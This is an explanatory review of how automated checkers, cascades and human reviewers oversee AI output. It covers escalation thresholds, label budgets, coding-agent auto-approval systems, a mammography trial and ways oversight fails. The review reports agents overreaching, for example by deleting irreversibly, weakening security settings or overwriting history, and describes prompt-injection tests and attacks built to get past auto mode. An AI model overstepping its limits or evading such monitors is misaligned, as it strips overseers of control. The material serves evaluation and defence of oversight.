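*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that consults at most one expert about each example. The method keeps a set of deferral rules that still fit the data. For each example, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to consult that expert if the remaining rules disagree about the expert's suitability. If the rules all agree, the expert's answer would add little information.

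On ten standard datasets, the method was about as accurate as the standard method. It needed 35% to 40% as many expert judgments when there were two experts, and less than 30% as many when there were more. Much of this reduction is guaranteed because the method consults at most one expert per example, which rules out at least half of the judgments when there are two experts. The experts were artificial, each perfect on one category and guessing on the rest, so real experts may be harder to tell apart.

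This saving applies only to training. A rule that took very little expert time to learn may still send 60% of outputs to people once it is in use. Alves and colleagues set limits that apply to the rule in use. They also reduce the training data needed in a different way, by learning from past records in which only one analyst judged each case.

### Dividing labels between tasks

People also check AI output to measure things such as the defect rate in each type of work. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a budget of human labels among many measurement tasks. For each task, an AI model makes many predictions, and people label a small sample of the same kind of item. The sample shows how far off the predictions are on average, so the AI's overall estimate can be corrected.

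After $n$ labels, the expected squared error of a task's estimate is $A/n$. Here $A$ is how much people's answers still vary once the AI's predictions have explained what they can. Each additional label reduces the error by about $A/n^2$, so the tenth label on a task is worth much less than the second. If the task has importance $w$ and each label costs $c$, the best division makes $wA/(cn^2)$ equal across tasks, which means that

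$$n \propto \sqrt{\frac{wA}{c}}.$$

Suppose two tasks are equally important and their labels cost the same, but $A$ is 4 for one and 1 for the other. The harder task should get twice as many labels. With 30 labels, a 20–10 split gives a total error of $4/20 + 1/10$, or 0.30, while an equal split gives 0.33. Giving all 30 to the harder task would leave the other with no correction. When the aim is to catch errors, however, leaving an entire class of outputs unchecked can be right.

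Nobody knows $A$ in advance, so Ye and colleagues begin with three labels per task and estimate $A$ from them. They then give each further label to the task where it seems likely to reduce the error most for its cost, with some allowance for tasks whose $A$ is still uncertain. In simulations with 100 tasks, their method matched the accuracy of equal division with up to 22.7% fewer labels.

On a real survey of 68 questions, with more than 2,000 respondents, the method saved at most 4.5%. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, equal division was more accurate. Yes-or-no questions were the main problem. If the first few people all say yes, the question looks easy, and the method moves to other questions while its estimate is still wrong.

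That survey also left little room for improvement, because dividing labels equally gave an error only about 10% higher than dividing them based on the true values of $A$. The gains grow when tasks differ more. In scenarios that the researchers constructed so that importance, cost and difficulty all varied together, their method's error was up to 40% lower than with equal division.

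## What have tests of escalation between checkers found?

Teams often have to rely on a cheap automated checker's own confidence to decide which outputs to escalate. On benchmarks, escalating the cases where its confidence is low usually saves a lot of money but adds little accuracy. Coding agents now use a similar arrangement to decide which actions need a person's approval, and Swedish researchers have tested one on mammograms in a randomised trial.

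### How a two-stage cascade works

A *cascade* is a sequence of checkers, cheapest first, in which each checker either decides on an output or escalates it. With two stages, the first checker gives every output a verdict and a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the output goes to the second checker, whose verdict is final.

If the cheap check costs 1 cent, the expensive one costs 20 cents, and the cascade escalates 30% of outputs, the average cost is $1 + 0.3 \times 20 = 7$ cents per output.

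Improving accuracy is harder. A cascade beats its expensive checker only if the cheap one does better on the outputs it keeps, because the verdicts on escalated outputs are the same either way. Suppose the cheap checker keeps 700 of 1,000 outputs and judges 95% of them correctly, while the expensive checker judges 80% of the other 300 correctly. The cascade gets 905 right. If the expensive checker would have judged 96% of the 700 correctly, using it for everything would get 912 right.

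A team can choose the threshold by trying several on a labelled sample and picking the one that scores best. But that score will be too high, because it is partly due to luck. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by choosing the threshold on one part of the sample, measuring the cascade on the rest, and repeating this with different splits.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose confidence thresholds that guarantees a minimum level of agreement with people. The LLM judges compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A user might require the judges' decisions to match the majority of human annotators at least 90% of the time. If even the last judge isn't confident enough, the case stays undecided.

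The method works better if the confidence scores are informative. A judge's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to its own verdict or by a number it outputs when prompted. Both measures were badly overconfident. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts matched people's 72% of the time, and both measures had an expected calibration error of about 0.22.

Jung and colleagues instead used *simulated annotators*. They showed the judge five earlier judgments by one human annotator and recorded the probability it gave to each possible verdict on the new case. They repeated this with examples from four other annotators and averaged the results. If the five simulated annotators disagree, the average is less extreme, so confidence is lower. The method cut the calibration error to about 0.10.

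To set the threshold, they start with a very strict one and lower it step by step on about 500 labelled cases. If $n$ cases clear the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on $k$ of them, the highest plausible rate of disagreement is the largest $R$ for which

$$\Pr[\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k] \ge \delta.$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of disagreements in $n$ cases if the true rate is $R$, and $\delta$ is the risk of failure that the user accepts, which was 10% in these tests. The method keeps the lowest threshold it reaches before this upper limit exceeds the target.

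When the target is at most 10% disagreement and 200 cases clear a threshold, the safety margin allows at most 14 disagreements among them, or 7%. Twenty disagreements would match the target exactly in the sample, but the true rate could easily be higher. In 1,000 runs on a set of summaries, choosing GPT-4 Turbo's threshold by the observed rate alone met the target in 47.5% of runs, while the method with the safety margin met it in 90.8%.

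Jung and colleagues applied this to a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The cascade decided 55.7% of cases on the summaries and 63.2% on chatbot answers, where the target was 85% agreement. GPT-4 Turbo made only 17.5% of the decisions on chatbot answers. These models are now old, but the method works with any judge.

With five simulated annotators per judge, the chatbot cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every pair. Using only one per judge made the cascade about a third cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo and only slightly reduced the share of cases it decided, to 60.9%.

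The guarantee assumes the labelled cases are a random sample of the same kind of work the judges will see later. When Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others, the cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This was a fairly mild change, since the requests and the type of judgment stayed the same.

The guarantee also covers only average agreement, so when defects are rare, a checker that catches none of them can still meet the target. A team could apply the method to accepted outputs alone and limit the share that are defective. But to show with 90% confidence that this share is below 0.1%, the team would need to label about 2,300 accepted outputs and find no defects.

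### When is confidence better than chance?

A cascade can save money even if it escalates cases at random, so a confidence score should do better than random escalation to be worth using.

The usual measure of a confidence score is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case the checker got right has higher confidence than a randomly chosen case it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

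A high AUROC isn't enough, as Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows. A case that is hard for the cheap model may be hard for the expensive one too, and escalating it then achieves nothing. For two models, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the shares of cases that the cheap and the expensive model get right. Let $A_1$ be the AUROC of the cheap model's confidence for its own correctness, and $A_2$ the AUROC of *the same* confidence for the expensive model's correctness. The gain in accuracy over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates from 0% to 100%, is

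$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose the cheap model is right 70% of the time, the expensive one is right 85% of the time, and $A_1$ is 0.75.

| $A_2$: how well the cheap model's confidence predicts the expensive model's correctness | Average gain over random escalation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (not at all) | 5.3 points |
| 0.65 | 3.3 points |
| 0.80 | 1.4 points |

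The cheap model is equally good at identifying its own errors in all three rows. The gain shrinks because the expensive model also gets more of the escalated cases wrong. Output C in the budget example, a long summary that the reviewer could hardly check, had the same problem.

Bouchard tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks, using nine ways of scoring confidence. The models answered questions rather than checking work, but a verdict is also an answer, so the formula applies to checkers too. The confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.80. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget.

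Longer cascades barely improved accuracy. Allowing three, four or five models gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest. Longer cascades have more thresholds, which can fit the sample by luck, but this explains only part of the result. On four of the five benchmarks, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget, even when Bouchard chose and scored the cascades on the same data.

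Bouchard then replaced the real confidence scores with simulated ones that had an AUROC of 0.9. With these scores, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. The gains disappeared when the scores had the same AUROC but mostly reflected how hard a question was for all the models. Before adding a third checker, a team should therefore find out whether that checker is right about the cases on which the first two fail.

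### Cascades of judges

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested cascades on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. The judgments covered nine sets of work, including chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots and essays by language learners. The cheap checker was Jev, a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Cases where Jev's answer was uncertain went to one of three LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These are among their developers' cheaper models, but they cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev.

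With cross-fitted thresholds, the cascades were less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine sets, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. The largest gain on the other three was 1.5 points, and choosing thresholds with hindsight raised it only to 2.0. Results were similar when the second stage used the developers' more expensive models.

The cascades gained so little because the LLM judges repeated most of Jev's confident mistakes, so there were few cases that Jev kept and got right but the LLM judge would have got wrong. The best cascade on each of the seven sets with graded criteria had at most 14 such cases. On the set with the 7.3-point shortfall, the best single judge was Jev when asked to rate each item on a scale instead of choosing a label, which cost less than adding a second checker and worked better.

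The savings were much larger than the gains in accuracy. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade that matched the best LLM judge cost less than half as much. This held for only four sets when the LLM judges marked all of an output's criteria at once, which made them cheaper. On the essays, Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing wrong verdicts from right ones, and the cascade that matched the LLM judge cost 99.8% as much.

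Rao and Callison-Burch tried a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, as the first stage. The Decider was the best single judge on six of the nine sets, so a cascade had little room to improve on it. The largest cross-fitted gain was 1.2 points.

### Checking whether evidence supports a claim

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) describes a two-stage test on 495 claims. Jev, the first stage, checked the claims against documents that were supposed to support them. The second stage was GPT-6 Astra, a leading model that costs 187 times as much. Both authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification and so has an interest in making it cheap.

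In the table below, *balanced accuracy* is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the checker identifies as unsupported. The recall for random escalation is the value expected from the two models' separate results.

| Checker | Claims escalated | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Cost per 1,000 claims |
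|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | None | 73.3% | 76.8% | $0.05 |
| Cascade, by Jev's confidence | 29.9% | 74.1% | 80.8% | $2.92 |
| Cascade, at random | 30.9% | 73.4% | 79.6% | $2.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | All | 73.8% | 85.9% | $8.93 |
| Cascade that escalates exactly Jev's errors | 20.2% | 82.9% | 87.9% | $1.60 |

The cascade was about as accurate as Astra for a third of the price, but escalating a similar share of claims at random achieved about the same result. Choosing claims by Jev's confidence worked better than choosing at random at all six escalation rates that Do Rosario and Atef tried, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, though the sample is too small to rule out luck. Bouchard's formula suggests that the advantage couldn't have been large. Jev judged 79.8% of the claims correctly, and its confidence predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.72. Even if that confidence were unrelated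 to Astra's mistakes, the average gain in ordinary accuracy over random choice would be only 3.6 points.

Jev's probability separated supported claims from unsupported ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.87. The lower figure is the relevant one for an escalation policy, because the policy has to find Jev's errors.

In the last row, a policy with perfect information about which verdicts are wrong beats Astra by nine points for less than a fifth of the price. No real policy can have that information, but the result shows that better information about these errors would help far more than a bigger budget.

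Jev and Astra have similar balanced accuracy because Astra wrongly rejects more supported claims (about 27%, against 18% for Jev) but accepts fewer unsupported ones. If 400 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported, Astra misses about 56 of them, the cascade 77 and Jev 93. Using Astra for every claim would then catch about 20 more unsupported claims than the cascade, at a cost of roughly 30 cents for each extra one caught. A team that publishes medical advice would probably pay that, even with more supported claims held up.

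The test also shows that a cascade can look better than it is when its threshold is tuned on the same claims used to score it. When Do Rosario and Atef tuned the threshold this way, balanced accuracy was 75.8%, 1.7 points higher than with cross-fitting, and the cost looked lower, at $1.62. With so few claims, the best threshold depended heavily on how they were split. In most splits it escalated 17% of claims, but in about a quarter it escalated 65%.

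### Automated approval of agents' actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that OpenAI uses to supervise its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything outside these limits, such as connecting to a website. In Auto-review mode, a separate model, rather than the user, reviews each request, considering what the user wanted, the security rules and the likely effects of the action.

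OpenAI gives this illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions in its own use of Codex:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

A user who approved actions by hand would have seen 720 requests instead of three. This setup differs from a cascade that escalates uncertain cases, because a person sees an action only after the automated reviewer has denied it. No person sees the 713 actions it approved, including any it nearly denied.

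The automated reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it saw. That rate measures how rarely it interrupts the work, not whether it is safe, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. If all seven denials were correct, the approval rate would be the same whether the reviewer missed one of eight dangerous requests or 63 of 70. OpenAI also measured a 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had approved. If the users were right, the other 0.9% were false alarms.

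Measuring recall requires actions known to be dangerous, which are scarce in OpenAI's own traffic, so the company created artificial ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting something irreversibly or weakening a security setting. It denied 99.3% of the actions in a test of *prompt injection*, in which text from a website or file contains hidden instructions to the agent. That test covered running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When deletions and tampering were included, recall fell to 90.2%, although OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious.

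On a harder test, the reviewer scored 96.1%, but it got credit for a run if it would have denied at least one action in that run. A reviewer with an independent 50% chance of denying each of five bad actions would score 97% on that measure.

Recall may differ in real use. Estimating how many dangerous actions are approved requires auditing a random sample of approvals. If careful checks of 713 sampled approvals found nothing dangerous, then by the rule of three, fewer than about 0.4% of approved actions would be dangerous. The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox would need a separate audit.

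### Comparable figures from Anthropic

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the feature allows a fixed list of safe actions and sends the rest to a two-stage automated checker. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons before deciding.

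| | Sound actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only remove flags, so it reduces false alarms but can't reduce misses and may increase them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the table's rates for overreaching actions, the first stage would flag about nine of them along with 849 sound ones, so about 1% of flagged actions would be dangerous. The second stage would leave about eight dangerous actions and 40 sound ones flagged, raising that share to 17%. Without the second stage, auto mode would interrupt the agent so often that many users would turn the mode off.

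The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment comparing auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent on practice projects. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Yan's experiment was too short to show such a decline.

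The testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding their review after auto mode would have raised recall from 89% to 89.6%. The testers probably took less care than they would have with their own files, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product beats manual approval. Still, the result suggests that a final human check adds little if the person has stopped reading.

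Auto mode's recall varies widely with the test, so a single recall figure means little without a description of the actions tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, wrote attacks to get past auto mode. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the projects it was protecting. By contrast, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test with deliberately ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed most of the dangerous actions.

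### A randomised trial in breast screening

Unlike any of these tests, a trial of breast screening in Sweden randomly assigned real work to different checking policies and then waited to see which errors came to light. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but the trial used an AI risk score to decide which ones needed a second reader.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists were told to call back any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the AI had obviously made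 a mistake. The system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or more, and radiologists turned on these marks after first looking at the images without them.

If 90% of mammograms get one reading and 10% get two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The actual cut was 44.2%, from 109,692 readings to 61,248.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Interval cancers*, the equivalent of escaped errors, are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

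| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. That range narrowly meets the trial's main aim, which was to show that AI-supported reading didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

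The rise in detection from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the additional cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The effect on escaped errors is therefore less certain than the rise in detection suggests.

The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing which mammograms got two readings, because the marks on suspicious areas may have helped radiologists find more cancers regardless of the number of readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, so there were no second readings to allocate, and AI support raised detection by 13.8%.

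The risk score was better at identifying the cancers that radiologists find than the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the same version of the system gave its top score to 87% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which screening tends to miss. A second reader who sees only the top tenth would therefore not see most interval cancers.

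### What carries over to AI-produced work

The trial supports moving second checks to the riskiest items when the risk score is good. It didn't test leaving the rest unread, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Another approach passed low-risk mammograms as normal with no human reading and gave the rest two readings with AI support. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this approach cut radiologists' work by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the share of women called back also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Those figures don't show how many cancers were in the mammograms that nobody read. The coding agents' cascades are closer to this approach than to the trial's, since people see almost none of the agents' actions.

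Breast screening is also an easier setting than code review in some ways. Cancers don't change when a hospital changes its AI system, whereas a new coding model may produce defects that the old risk score can't detect. The AI system that reads a mammogram had no part in producing it, while an LLM judge may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Most of the radiologists read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year, so they were probably more consistent than a developer who reviews many kinds of code change.

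The trial's design applies to software review better than its numbers do. A software company could randomly assign pull requests to its current review rule or to a risk-based one, then count the defects that surface later under each. The Swedish trial needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. If escaped defects were ten times as common, about 10,000 pull requests would give a similarly precise comparison. The company would have to keep both review rules unchanged during the test and wait long enough for defects to appear.

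## Where do escalation policies fail?

An escalation policy fails when the first checker is confident but wrong, because the work never reaches the second checker, which could have corrected the mistake. The team's own statistics may still look good. Policies also fail when a system retries until something passes, when models or tasks change, when a model learns in training what its checker rewards, and when several checkers each leave a problem to the others.

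### Confident misses

In a cascade where people read only the outputs that an automated checker flags, they can't catch the defects it misses. If the checker flags a share $r_1$ of defects and reviewers catch a share $r_2$ of those, the cascade's recall is $r_1 r_2$. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are defective, $r_1$ is 70% and $r_2$ is 90%. The cascade catches 126 defects and misses 74. Perfect reviewers would catch only 14 more, because the other 60 were never flagged. These unflagged defects make up a share $b(1-r_1)$ of all outputs, where $b$ is the base rate of defects. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) also separates out this term because reviewers never see these defects.

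As with the AI code reviewers, reliable flags can hide how many errors a checker misses. When ten agents checked their own work in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), about 93% of their error reports were right, but the agents missed many errors.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often checkers miss wrong answers in cascades that solve mathematics problems. A cheap model answered each problem, and a second model accepted or rejected the answer without seeing the answer key. A third model, sometimes the same as the second, replaced the rejected answers. The researchers then used the key to calculate what they call the *blind-spot rate*, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted, which is 1 minus its recall. The cheap models came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the checkers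 came from OpenAI.

| Model that answered | Checker | Problems | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | GPT-4o mini | School word problems | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | GPT-4o mini | School word problems | 55% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-4o mini | Hard competition problems | 42% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini | Hard competition problems | 5% to 9% |

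Rajput and colleagues think better models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for a fixed checker to catch. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the rise in missed mistakes. As a model makes fewer real mistakes, a larger share of its answers marked wrong are actually right, and a checker should accept those.

Escaped errors can fall even when the blind-spot rate rises. If a model's error rate falls from 60% to 10% while the blind-spot rate rises from 12% to 55%, the share of outputs with an escaped error falls from 7.2% to 5.5%. But this drop is much smaller than the sixfold drop in the model's error rate.

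On the hard problems, a stronger checker, GPT-4.1, missed only 5% of the wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that using a checker strong enough to catch these errors cancels the savings. That puts too much of the blame on the checker, because most of the cost came from giving hard problems to a weak model. About 37 of the 46 percentage points were real errors, and even a perfect checker would have escalated 39% of the answers.

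Reviewing some of the unflagged outputs makes a cascade less dependent on its first checker. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for food-assistance payments in the United States. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone met the target error rate in 17 jurisdictions, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25.

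### Learning only from escalated cases

A team that reviews only escalated outputs never finds out which of the others were defective. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the *selective labels* problem, a term from a 2017 paper on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court can learn whether a defendant would have missed trial only by releasing them.

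Rajput and colleagues show how badly this can mislead a team that also trains on its escalated cases. In each round, they fine-tuned the cheap model on corrected versions of the answers the checker had rejected. The cascade's estimated error rate, which came from the same checker, stayed near 3% throughout, but 14% to 32% of the answers that reached users were wrong when measured against the answer key.

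The retraining itself made the cheap model worse, whichever stronger model supplied the corrections. Without retraining, the true error rate stayed near 13%. The experiment covered only mathematics, with one training run per setting, so the size of the decline may not carry over to other cases. The estimate would probably fail in those cases too, because a checker that has accepted a wrong answer will usually accept it again.

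None of these loops improved the cheap model, so the researchers built a simple simulation in which retraining worked. The error rate in answers reaching users fell from 33% to 25% and then stopped falling, while the checker's estimate of it stayed below 5%. The training data never included the errors the checker had accepted, so the model could improve on them only as a side effect of learning other things. When the loop also trained the model on accepted answers as if they were correct, the error rate stopped falling at 30%.

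A random audit of accepted outputs can estimate what the checker misses. In *TensorBound* (2026), a study of one kind of software failure, for example, an initial filter excluded 6,729 records and kept 780. Human reviewers confirmed 264 of the kept records as relevant failures. Two reviewers then read 600 of the excluded records and found four more.

The filter was correct on 99.3% of the sampled exclusions. But if the sample was representative, the filter missed about 45 failures ($6{,}729 \times 4/600$), so its recall was 264 out of 309, or 85%.

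Four misses are too few for a precise estimate. The true total could plausibly be from 12 to 114, which puts recall between 70% and 96%. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many records. At ten minutes a record, each reviewer would need 100 hours for the 600 records and 400 hours for the larger audit.

An auditor can find more misses for the same effort by choosing risky-looking outputs more often. The auditor then has to correct the estimate for the uneven sampling, usually by *inverse-propensity weighting*. If the auditor picks output $i$ with probability $q_i$, each defect found in it counts as $1/q_i$ defects. A defect in an output with a one-in-50 chance of being audited counts as 50, and one in an output with a one-in-five chance counts as five. According to *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), audits aimed at risky cases give a distorted picture without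 this correction, even before anything changes.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody audits. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) therefore recommends recording the probability of every audit and keeping a minimum audit rate in each segment of the work. Very low rates are also a problem, because a single defect with a weight of 1,000 can dominate the estimate.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system at Pinterest that uses such weights. A model scores posts that simpler filters couldn't classify, and people review those that score above a threshold. The new model passed 42% of these posts without review, compared with 20% under the old one. Audits estimated the share of low-quality posts that it let through at 13%, slightly below the old model's figure.

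Gao and colleagues also tested ways of choosing data for monthly retraining. In one month's test, the model retrained on its known mistakes missed 72% of low-quality posts when it passed the lower-scoring half. Scoring posts at random would miss 50%. The model retrained on a representative sample missed 16%.

Over the whole test period, retraining on a representative sample reduced the average miss rate from 22% to 18%. Retraining on a mixture that included recent and uncertain cases but had to stay close to the normal range of posts reduced it to 13%. Feedback from escalated cases can therefore improve a model if the training data still resembles everything the model will see.

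Training on audited outputs may remove few of the errors that checkers miss. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, auditing 40% of the items and training on the results lowered the error rate only from 25% to 22%. Using four checkers with independent blind spots lowered it to 14%, but real checkers miss many of the same errors, so adding three more checkers would probably help less than it did in the simulation.

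### Retrying until a check passes

When another attempt takes few resources, a system may keep generating answers until the checker accepts one. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, then over 1,000 attempts the checker accepts 190 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so 70% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the checker accepts about 10 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted answers are correct.

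Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If each attempt is right with probability $p$ and the checker accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and $u$ of wrong ones, the chance of ending up with a correct answer within $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{tp}{s}\left[1 - (1-s)^N\right], \qquad s = tp + u(1-p).$$

More attempts raise the chance that at least one answer passes the check, but not the share of accepted answers that are correct.

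| Maximum attempts | Model right 20% of the time: ends with a correct answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Model right 1% of the time: ends with a correct answer | Ends with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 56% | 23% | 4% | 40% |
| 20 | 70% | 30% | 8% | 82% |

In the remaining cases, no answer passes the check. On a hard task this is often better, because the system can then escalate to a person instead of delivering a wrong answer marked as passing.

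An answer that passes only after many attempts is less likely to be correct. If half the tasks are of the easier kind in the table and half are of the harder kind, 53% of answers that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 12% of those that first pass on the twentieth, because most of the tasks still unsolved by then are hard ones. A team could therefore limit the number of attempts and escalate the tasks that reach the limit.

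Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed a ceiling on what retrying can achieve on real programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed each benchmark's ordinary tests, then used a much larger set of tests to judge whether those programs were correct. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however often they retried. When wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models, even if the attempts themselves were free.

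Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass, with pass rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time, a weak one is right 10% of the time, and all correct programs pass. At Iyengar's pass rates, 1,000 attempts by the strong model give 900 correct programs and 31 wrong ones that pass, so 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. The same number of attempts by the weak model gives 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

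Improving the checker raises the limit on how accurate accepted answers can be. If the checker in the first example accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, accepted answers would be correct 96% of the time for the stronger model and 49% for the weaker one. Using several LLM judges instead of one doesn't reliably improve the checker. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls barely helped on that benchmark but did help on a set of science questions.

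Retrying only the answers that a checker flags can still spoil right ones, as human review can. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), retries fixed about 12% of the wrong answers that a detector flagged. The paper's other figures imply that retries also spoiled about 75% of the right ones it flagged. At those rates, retrying helps only if at least 86% of the flagged answers are wrong. In the paper, 87.6% were wrong, so retrying helped very slightly. Doubling the share of wrong answers that retries fixed would have helped about as much as eliminating the detector's false alarms.

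### Outdated thresholds

A team usually sets its escalation threshold using past outputs, but the same score may mean something different when a new model produces the work. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to check wrong answers from a small and a large Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the large model's wrong answers than the small model's. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine accepted more of the large model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. A test suite that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to reset, so a team using one would need new tests.

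The right threshold also depends on what happens after a rejection. In Iyengar's test of an agent that repairs software, the agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs when it submitted its only attempt unchecked. Rejecting attempts that scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second try. With four or more attempts to choose from, a strict threshold was better.

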